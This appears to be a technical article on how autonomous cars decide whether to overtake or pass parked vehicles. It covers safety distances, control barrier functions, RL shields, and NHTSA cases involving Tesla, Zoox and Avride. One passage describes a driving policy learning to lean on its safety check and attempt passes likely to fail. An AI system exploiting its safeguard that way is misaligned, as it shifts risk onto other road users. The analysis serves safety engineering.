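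A car that brakes while passing a parked van stays in the oncoming lane, because the van does not move away. Suppose the car is going round the van at 30 km/h and has 20 m of the bypass left when the gap to an oncoming car falls to 77 m, the RSS distance in the first row of the earlier table. If it carries on, it gets back into its lane in 2.4 seconds, about a second before the two would meet. If it instead holds its speed for the one-second response time and then brakes at 5 m/s², it stops nearly 5 m short of the end of the bypass. An oncoming driver who also brakes will stop in time, but one who doesn't will reach the car 1.8 seconds after it stops, and the car would need 2.5 seconds to pull away and clear the lane.

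A backup controller for passing should therefore compare how soon each option gets the car out of the opposing lane, and treat stopping there as a hazard. In the van example, it may have to allow a brief violation of the RSS distance when the alternative is stopping in front of the oncoming car.

### What must be true before the car pulls out

Some published planners have explicit conditions for entering another lane. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, calls this "lane borrowing". A developer's blog post, *apollo决策规划学习*, quotes a reply on the project's GitHub page that gives two conditions. The obstacle must count as static, meaning its speed is below a set threshold, and Apollo's car must be travelling below a maximum speed for lane borrowing.

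Neither condition concerns oncoming traffic, so the gap needs its own check, though the first condition does limit how long the car stays out. According to the reply, developers can remove the static check and raise the speed threshold, and the car will then try to pass anything slower than the new threshold. This can keep the car out much longer. At 30 km/h, it takes 3 seconds to gain 25 m on a parked van, but 9 seconds to gain the same distance on a tractor doing 20 km/h.

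Apollo also plans alternatives. *Path Bounds Decider*, another developer's walkthrough of the code, describes how Apollo calculates a path that stays in the lane as well as one that borrows the neighboring lane, and has a fallback for when the normal calculation fails. The fallback covers 100 m or eight seconds of driving, whichever is longer. An earlier paper from the project, *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (2018), describes a planner that computes a trajectory for each lane in parallel and compares them.

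The planner in *Safe-by-Construction Autonomous Vehicle Overtaking using Control Barrier Functions and Model Predictive Control* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tries at every step to compute two complete manoeuvres, one ending in front of the slower vehicle and one ending behind it. The car starts to pass only if both exist, and switches to the second if it can no longer complete the first.

Both plans have to respect a control barrier function. This is a safety margin $h$ with a limit on how quickly it may shrink:

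$$\dot{h} \ge -\kappa(h)$$

Here $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which the margin changes, and $\kappa(h)$ falls to zero along with the margin. The closer the car gets to zero margin, the more slowly it may approach it, so it never crosses. For an oncoming vehicle, $h$ is the gap minus a distance equal to the square of the closing speed divided by twice the maximum braking rate. With both vehicles at 90 km/h and braking of 5 m/s², the margin reaches zero at a gap of 250 m, very close to the RSS figure.

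If a person is driving the oncoming vehicle, the planner assumes the worst case, that they will accelerate as hard as they can up to the speed limit. It assumes only that the vehicle being passed may speed up or slow down but will not alternate between the two. Yuan and colleagues concede that if the driver being passed copied every change in the car's speed, the car could neither get ahead nor drop back, and no control method would be safe.

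In one simulated scenario, the oncoming vehicle was too fast for any pass to succeed. A standard planner with no return plan was unsafe in all 30 runs. The planner with two plans was safe in all 30 because it abandoned the pass each time and stayed more than 85 m from the oncoming vehicle.

A second experiment shows more clearly what the return plan does to completion. As the slower vehicle accelerated harder, the car completed fewer passes:

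| Acceleration of the vehicle being passed | Completed passes | Closest approach to the oncoming vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 m/s² | 29 of 30 | 18.3 m |
| 3–5 m/s² | 11 of 30 | 5.5 m |
| 5–7 m/s² | 0 of 30 | 72.4 m |

The middle row is the hardest case, since neither finishing the pass nor aborting it was clearly right. Real drivers accelerate more gently than this. The vehicles that Llorca and García filmed sped up by at most 15 km/h during a pass, which over six to nine seconds is well under 1 m/s². Aborts for this reason would probably be rare, although the simulated car never exceeded 70 km/h and a faster pass leaves less time to detect the problem.

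### The freezing robot problem

Strict entry conditions can keep a car waiting indefinitely even when every prediction is accurate. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, studied this problem in robots that move through crowds. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. They called this the freezing robot problem. It happens because the planner predicts people's movements as though the robot were not there, when in practice people make room for it. They showed that uncertainty about where each person will go contributes little to the problem.

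The same thing can happen behind a parked van. Suppose oncoming cars pass at 50 km/h, one every nine seconds, so they are 125 m apart. The standing-start bypass uses 105 m of road, and the RSS distance at the end of it is about 78 m with the first row's settings. The car needs 183 m, so no gap in this traffic is long enough. Better sensors would not help, because the car already has the exact position and speed of every vehicle.

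A human driver would often go, expecting the next car to slow down. If that car slows to 40 km/h, it covers 64 m during the bypass instead of 80, and the time to spare at the end rises from 0.9 to 1.8 seconds.

Interaction-aware prediction builds people's responses to the robot into its plan. Trautman and Krause's *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015) describes a method that predicts everyone's movements jointly, including how they cooperate to avoid collisions, so the robot can choose a path that is safe provided people adjust a little. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly argue that a car that changes lanes only when nobody behind would have to adjust at all is too cautious in most societies and blocks traffic.

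On a two-way road, though, wrongly expecting another driver to cooperate can cause a head-on crash. A planner that assumes the oncoming driver will slow to 40 km/h could accept a gap of 100 m. If the driver stays at 50 km/h, the two vehicles meet before the planner's car has finished the bypass. Self-play can teach this expectation, because the simulated drivers described earlier learn to brake for a car that pulls out too late.

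The car can reduce the danger by checking whether the oncoming driver is yielding while there is still room to stop. Two seconds after setting off at 1.5 m/s², it has moved 3 m and can halt within another metre. A driver who intends to make room has usually begun to slow by then. If the oncoming driver hasn't, the car should stop and steer back behind the van. A prediction that the driver will yield can then justify starting to move, but not committing to the pass.

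### A pass in stages

A passing controller can put these conditions in order:

| Stage | What must be true to go on | What to do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | The obstacle is staying put or is much slower than the car, and there is space to return to beyond it | Stay behind it |
| Edge out | The car can move left within its own lane and leave room for oncoming traffic | Stay behind it |
| Pull out | The visible clear road covers the whole pass and a margin, and a path back exists | Return to the middle of the lane |
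| Commit | The exit is still clear, and any driver the plan relies on has visibly slowed | Drop back now |
| Return | The space beyond the obstacle is still free | Take whichever way out of the opposing lane is quickest |

The space beyond the obstacle is easy to overlook. If the van is the last vehicle in a queue, the car can have no room to return to its lane after passing, even if the opposing lane is empty for 200 m.

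Edging 75 cm to the left, as described earlier, roughly doubles the car's view past a truck. The move has little downside, because the car stays in its own lane and has no manoeuvre to abort if the road turns out to be occupied.

The point of commitment depends on the obstacle. With the truck, it comes roughly when the car's front bumper is halfway along the trailer. With the van, it comes before the car draws alongside, because from there the car can only get back by reversing. Until the point of commitment, aborting should be routine. Palatti and colleagues' system aborts when it predicts a collision before the end of the pass. The car then aims for a point behind the slower vehicle, at a lower speed than that vehicle's. The system's path planner plans only one second ahead, so the decision to abort needs a separate prediction that covers the rest of the pass.

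A car that aborts a pass can still complete it later. During one test of the Tallinn shuttle, Malayjerdi and colleagues watched it abort for a simulated oncoming car and pull out again as soon as that car had gone by. The shuttle then aborted sharply when a real car appeared, and completed the pass on a later attempt. Its speed limit was 15 km/h, so it had far more time to abort or try again than a car on a rural road would have.

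### What checks do to collisions and completion

A safety check that is poorly matched to the driving policy can increase both collisions and delay. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared two safeguards on the same simulated driver, a standard car-following model. One intervened based on a fixed calculation of where other vehicles could go. The other intervened only if the driver would not avoid the collision unaided.

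| Over about 7,200 km | Fixed safeguard | Adapted safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 66 | 43 |
| Interventions per 1,000 km | 96.3 | 51.0 |
| Hard braking per 1,000 km | 95.5 | 3.9 |
| Travel time | 127.9 h | 121.7 h |

Nearly every intervention by the fixed safeguard involved hard braking. The adapted safeguard intervened about half as often, and the car crashed less and arrived sooner. The encounters were deliberately dangerous, so the collision counts are far higher than in ordinary traffic. The result suggests that engineers should adapt the safeguard to the policy it supervises, but this weakens the case for a separate safeguard, because they must then re-examine it whenever they retrain the policy.

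*Safe and Sample-efficient Reinforcement Learning for Clustered Dynamic Environments* (2023) shows freezing in a simulated vehicle that had to cross an area full of moving obstacles. Without a safety check, the policy learned to stay at the bottom edge, where no obstacle could reach it, and succeeded in 2 per cent of runs. With a check, success rose to 50.2 per cent and collisions almost disappeared, but the vehicle failed to get across in 49 per cent of runs. A less conservative version of the check raised success to 68.6 per cent and cut those failures to 30 per cent, with collisions still at about 1 per cent.

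In one of the few remaining collisions, four obstacles closed in from three directions and left no safe action. A car caught between a truck and an oncoming vehicle can also run out of safe actions. At that point, a check that judges one moment at a time cannot prevent a collision. It would have had to block the pass several seconds earlier.

### Training with the check switched on

If the check is active only after training, the policy will encounter situations that were absent from its training, such as the check stopping the car in the middle of a pass. Training with the check active lets the policy learn to recover from these situations. It also provides longer drives to learn from, because fewer end in a crash.

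In several experiments, policies trained with a safety check learned faster or crashed far less during training. In *Autonomous Driving using Safe Reinforcement Learning by Incorporating a Regret-based Human Lane-Changing* (2019), a lane-changing policy trained under a safety supervisor had no collisions during training, while 8.6 per cent of the unsupervised policy's training drives ended in a collision. The supervised policy also earned much larger rewards early on. In *ShieldNN* (2020), a policy with a filter hit obstacles three times in all of its training, while the unfiltered policy was still hitting obstacles in 47 per cent of drives at the end of training.

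Some shields do not prevent all collisions. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) used a shield during training and still recorded collisions, which the study attributes partly to a more demanding simulation. The doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes its work as the first to use shielding for collision avoidance in realistic driving simulators, so most of the earlier evidence comes from simplified settings. In the original shielding paper, for example, the car drove round a block on a 480-by-480-pixel map, where the only danger was hitting a wall.

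Training behind a check can also teach a policy to rely on it. If the check prevents every crash, a bad decision to pull out costs only the time lost in the abort. In the 40-second example from the second section, following the truck returned 26.7 points and a successful pass returned 36. Suppose an aborted pass returns 24, because the car has to brake and build up speed again. The policy then gains by pulling out whenever the chance of an abort is below

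$$\frac{36 - 26.7}{36 - 24} \approx 0.78$$

The policy would attempt passes that fail three times out of four, and each failure puts the car in the opposing lane, where it depends on the safety check. If each intervention by the check subtracts 20 points, the policy attempts a pass only when the chance of failure is below 29 per cent. Too large a penalty would again produce a policy that never pulls out.

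A safety check that is very strict in training keeps the policy from practising the passes it will later need. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020) updates its safety check, called a shield, as the policy improves. In its car-following test, the policy with a fixed, conservative shield slowed down first, while the policy with the updated shield closed the gap to the car ahead sooner and still avoided a crash. Engineers could similarly loosen the conditions for starting a pass as the policy gets better at aborting one, as long as the simulated oncoming drivers do not always brake for it.

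## What road incidents show about progress and caution

Incident reports describe what a car did and sometimes what its maker believes went wrong, but they rarely show what its training rewarded. A car may enter the opposing lane because its driving policy puts too much weight on progress, or because it misread a lane marking, followed a faulty map or received a new route too late to turn properly. Investigations and recalls involving Tesla, Zoox and Avride in 2025 and 2026 show how hard these causes are to tell apart.

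### Tesla's opposing-lane reports

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened investigation PE25012 into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software on 7 October 2025. FSD is a driver-assistance system that can steer, brake and change lanes, but the driver must supervise it at all times. NHTSA's opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers about 2.88 million vehicles and 58 incidents, 14 of them crashes. The incidents injured 23 people and killed nobody.

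NHTSA counted opposing-lane reports separately from red-light reports. The crash reports in the table are those that companies file under a standing NHTSA order.

| Alleged behaviour | Complaints | Crash reports | Media reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to stop, or to stay stopped, at a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 | 25 |
| Entering an opposing lane, crossing a double yellow line or turning the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 | 22 |
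| Driving straight on from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 | 11 |

NHTSA warns that the totals overlap because some complaints allege more than one failure. Although they happen to add up to 58, they do not establish that 38 per cent of the incidents involved the opposing lane.

NHTSA does not say that any of the 22 opposing-lane reports involved overtaking or passing a parked vehicle. In some, the car entered the opposing lane during or just after a turn. In others, it crossed a double yellow line while driving straight, which could include going around an obstacle. Some drivers apparently had little warning or chance to intervene.

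A misread lane layout explains the turning errors better than a reward for progress does, because a car that turns into the wrong side of a road gains almost no time and may soon have to stop. A reward for progress is a more plausible explanation for the red-light reports, since a waiting car makes no progress and some of the cars drove into the intersection after stopping completely. But several of those incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem. A policy that was generally willing to run red lights would probably do so in many places, so the cluster suggests a local cause, such as a map error or a signal that the car mistook for its own.

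### What Tesla's logs could settle

On 3 December 2025, NHTSA sent Tesla a list of questions (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). By then the agency had 80 reports: 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. This was a 38 per cent rise from 58, although Electrek (2026) called it a 60 per cent jump.

For every crash, NHTSA asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first traffic violation. Tesla was to state how the system classified the signals, signs and lane markings, whether it was right, whether the map disagreed, and which lane the car planned to enter. Answers to these questions would separate several possible causes:

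| What the log shows | Cause it supports |
|---|---|
| The system read the opposing lane as one for its own direction | Perception |
| The cameras read the road correctly, but the car followed a wrong map | Mapping |
| The system read the road correctly, but a late change of route left too little room to turn | Routing |
| The system identified the opposing lane correctly and planned to enter it anyway | Planning, including what the policy learned to value |

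Even the last result would not prove that a progress reward was the cause. The policy might have copied human drivers who cut corners, or it might have predicted that an oncoming car would slow down. If a single network turns camera images directly into a path, the signs and markings the car records may also differ from the information that determined the path.

Tesla answered slowly. In NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), dated 15 January, the company explained that a keyword search had left 8,313 records to check by hand. Staff could check about 300 a day, and many of the records were unrelated to traffic violations. Tesla then expected to process ten relevant incidents a week. At that rate, the 80 reports that NHTSA already held could take eight weeks if each described a separate incident.

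NHTSA (2026) later gave the company until 13 April to describe its software changes. In another *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), dated 20 March, the agency set a final deadline of 17 April for the crash timelines and supporting data.

NHTSA is separately investigating how FSD performs in glare, dust and other conditions that reduce visibility. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that the regulator upgraded this investigation to an engineering analysis in March 2026. The upgrade is not a finding about opposing lanes or red lights.

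Tesla's general defence is that it has repeatedly told drivers that the system cannot drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene. Regulators reply that many drivers involved in accidents had no warning before the car behaved erratically, Ott reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*. This dispute is about who should have prevented the outcome, and it does not settle why the software made the manoeuvre.

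### Zoox cars that stopped in front of oncoming traffic

Zoox, a robotaxi company, recalled the software on 332 vehicles in December 2025 because they sometimes crossed lane lines unnecessarily at or near intersections. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), traces the problem to a drive on 26 August, when a robotaxi made a wide right turn, crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped temporarily in front of oncoming traffic.

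Zoox monitored its driving data until 5 December and found 62 unnecessary partial or full crossings. In some such crossings, the car could stop in front of the oncoming lane. Zoox acknowledged that an oncoming driver might not notice or react to the stopped car, but it recorded no collisions.

The lack of collisions in the 62 crossings is weak evidence that they were safe. If each crossing had carried a 5 per cent chance of a crash, there would still have been about a 4 per cent chance of no crashes at all. The true risk was probably much lower, since many crossings may have happened on an empty road, but 62 crossings are far too few to show that.

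Progress plays a different role in each of the causes Zoox named. One cause was mislabelled double-parked vehicles. The filing does not describe the error, but the system may have mistaken a car waiting in a queue for one parked beside the kerbside row. A robotaxi that pulls out to pass a queue, as it sensibly might for a double-parked car, can be left in the opposing lane with no space to return to. Apollo's requirement that an obstacle be static would not prevent this mistake, because a queueing car can also be stationary.

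Correcting the labels would reduce these crossings without discouraging the robotaxi from passing vehicles that really are double-parked, as a heavier opposing-lane penalty would.

Unexpected routing changes were another cause. A car that receives a new route close to an intersection may have too little room to reach the correct lane or make a tight turn. It can skip the turn and take a longer route, or try to turn anyway and swing across the line. The routing system creates the problem, but the planner's preference for progress could still determine how the car responds.

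Zoox also attributed some lane-line crossings to poorly executed attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic at intersections. These crossings could have happened without a progress reward. The planner may have weighted one traffic rule too heavily, or it may have had the right goal but executed the maneuver badly.

The causes stated in the filing support changes to labelling, routing and behaviour at intersections. But the filing does not describe how Zoox trained its software or what its planner optimised, so we can't use it to estimate how much crash risk the system would accept to save time.

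### Avride and "inappropriate assertiveness"

NHTSA came closer to naming an objective in its investigation of Avride, a startup whose automated cars carry Uber passengers in Dallas. It opened the case on 6 May 2026 with *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026), which covers about 200 vehicles and 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. The crashes caused property damage and one alleged minor injury.

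After a preliminary review of video from each crash, NHTSA wrote that the system's performance may indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". The cars moved into vehicles in an adjacent lane, failed to slow for vehicles ahead or entering their lane, and struck stationary objects that partly blocked the way. The crashes did not mainly involve oncoming traffic.

Some road incidents resemble a pass around a parked van. Jones, in *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes*, describes an Avride taxi that merged into a van while avoiding a truck. The taxi had to choose between waiting behind an obstacle and moving sideways into a lane that another vehicle was using. If both vehicles were travelling in the same direction at similar speeds, the impact would be much milder than a head-on crash, but deciding whether the gap is large enough is a similar problem.

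On video, an assertive car that detects the van, predicts its path correctly and moves over expecting it to yield can look the same as a less competent car that fails to detect the van or misjudges where it is going. The crashes with stationary objects, which Jones says included a dumpster, are harder to blame on assertiveness. A dumpster cannot yield, so the car either misjudged its position or accepted too small a clearance. Jones also notes that some of the crashes involved other drivers turning into the robotaxis.

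Avride's own explanation points to incompetence. Its recall filing of 19 August, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), covers 223 vehicles and attributes the problem to situations in which the system could carry out "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". If that is right, a check based on the system's own uncertainty would have missed some of the danger, just as ten networks can all choose the same unsafe pass.

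The company fixed the problem by limiting sideways movement, restricting which lanes the car may enter, and blocking lane changes when the system identifies a potential conflict. These measures resemble the external safety checks in the previous section. They could reduce crashes whether the original fault was in prediction or in a preference for progress, so fewer crashes would not be evidence for either cause. The block also works only if the system identifies the conflict, which is a weakness if the system was confidently wrong before.

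A trained operator was in the driver's seat in all the crashes, and Jones found only one case in which the operator reportedly tried to intervene. According to Avride's filing, the sideways movements could begin with limited warning, leaving the operator too little time to intervene. A supervising driver may face the same difficulty when a car swerves into the opposing lane.

### When an incident points to a reward for progress

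The table sets out how a preference for progress could explain the behaviour in these cases, and what else could.

| Observed behaviour | How progress could explain it | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla leaves a red light after stopping | Waiting earns nothing | The system read another lane's signal |
| Tesla turns into the opposing lane | Cutting the corner saves a little time | The system misread the lane layout or used a wrong map |
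| Zoox goes round a stationary vehicle | Passing is quicker than waiting | The system mistook a queue for double parking |
| Zoox crosses a line to keep an intersection clear | No obvious gain | The planner tried to follow a different rule |
| Avride merges into a van | Going round the truck is quicker than waiting | The system mispredicted the van's path |
| Avride hits a stationary object | Squeezing past saves time | The system misjudged the object's position |

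Progress is a possible cause in five of the six rows, which is partly why it is an unreliable diagnosis. Almost any error that does not involve braking keeps the car moving, so an observer can nearly always describe it as impatience.

A better test comes from the reward arithmetic in the second section, where a longer wait raised the acceptable crash probability. If the reward for progress causes unsafe entries into the opposing lane, they should become more common as the expected delay grows, even when the oncoming gap and the view stay the same. If the cause is instead a misread lane marking, they should be about equally common whether the expected delay is two seconds or two minutes. To run this test, investigators would need the expected delay for each entry and for similar situations in which the car waited.

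Another test would be to change a car's driving style, for example through adjustable reward weights like Gigaflow's, while keeping the same sensors, maps and routing. If unsafe passes then increased, that would be good evidence that the objective was responsible. NHTSA's December letter asks for the FSD software version and map version in each incident, but not for any driving-style setting the driver had chosen. Without that setting, investigators could miss a difference between two cars running the same software version.

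Comparing drivers who choose an assertive setting with those who choose a gentle one would be misleading, because they may use different roads and supervise the car differently. A company could avoid this by assigning the settings at random for a trial, or by comparing the same drivers on the same routes before and after a change. Neither comparison would be convincing if the company updated the perception software at the same time.

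Speeding would be a more direct sign of a preference for progress than a wrong turn, because a speeding car gains distance every second. In October 2026 NHTSA opened a review, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed past schools. The petitioner supplied three links to videos, and NHTSA will use the review to decide whether to grant the petition. Even if the allegation is true, the cars may have sped because they missed the signs or didn't have the hours when the lower limit applies.

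### Why the counts are not rates

Dividing incidents by vehicles gives an absurd comparison between Tesla and Zoox. Zoox found one unnecessary crossing for every 5.4 recalled vehicles, while NHTSA initially had one opposing-lane report for every 131,000 Teslas, which makes Zoox's rate about 24,000 times higher.

Most of that difference probably comes from how the companies and the regulator collected the reports. Zoox searched its own driving data and counted crossings that harmed nobody. Most of NHTSA's Tesla reports came from drivers who chose to complain. The vehicle total also includes every Tesla equipped with FSD, even those whose owners rarely use it, whereas robotaxis may drive for much of the day.

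NHTSA's letter asked Tesla for part of the missing information: the miles driven each month with FSD engaged, not engaged or suspended. This would give a rate per mile, but even that can hide a large difference in how two policies handle a blocked lane. The following figures are invented:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven | 1 million km | 1 million km |
| Times an obstacle blocked the lane | 1,000 | 100 |
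| Unsafe entries into the opposing lane | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe entries per million km | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe entries per blocked lane | 0.5% | 5% |

Policy B looks as safe as policy A because it drives mostly on roads where it rarely needs to pass anything. When it meets an obstacle, it is ten times as likely as policy A to enter the opposing lane unsafely.

A fair comparison would count the situations that could lead a car into the opposing lane, such as blocked lanes and turns across traffic, and record the visible distance and oncoming traffic in each. It would also count the safe gaps that the car did not use, because a policy that never leaves its lane has no opposing-lane incidents, even if it often waits needlessly. In its documents on the Tesla, Zoox and Avride cases, NHTSA counts violations, lane crossings or crashes, but not needless waits.

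Human supervision distorts crash rates further. If supervising drivers prevent nine crashes in ten, a supervised system will have the same crash rate as an unsupervised one that is ten times safer. Records of when and why drivers took over would help correct for this. Avride used such records, along with near misses, when it reassessed its incidents. Companies would need a shared definition of a near miss before anyone could compare their near-miss counts.

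Outsiders have little of this data. Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public* describes the company's request that a judge block the release of crash details sought by the *Washington Post*. Tesla argued that competitors could use them to assess each version of its software. That commercial concern is plausible, but researchers would also need to compare versions to find out whether a software change made the cars less cautious. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raises the same problem of redacted federal records.

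Sometimes it is unclear whether the driving system was engaged. After a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in California in October 2026, its driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Digital Trends notes that nobody had independently confirmed this, although the car's logs could. Researchers would have to decide how to treat such cases before calculating incident rates.

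### Checking whether a fix worked

Zoox and Avride both released their fixes in stages, which makes before-and-after comparisons possible. Zoox's first update, on 7 November 2025, addressed some of the causes, and another followed on 19 December. The company counted 62 crossings over 101 days, and 28 of those days came after the first update. If that update had made no difference and the cars had driven equally far each day, about 17 of the crossings would have come after it. The filing does not say how many did, so it does not show how much the update helped.

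Avride finished installing its main fix on 27 April 2026, nine days before NHTSA opened its investigation. The company believes this fix resolved the problem, and it added a collision warning for operators in a later update. It counts 21 incidents between December and April, compared with the 16 crashes in NHTSA's opening document. With so few events, several weeks without a crash could easily be luck, so comparing near misses per lane change before and after the fix would be more informative.

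Waymo recalled robotaxi software that could let its cars pass stopped school buses with their red lights flashing, and reported that it had updated every affected vehicle by 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after that date. The update may still have had some effect, since the cars may have driven more miles and met more school buses afterwards. Comparing the number of illegal passes per encounter with a stopped bus before and after the update would show whether it did.
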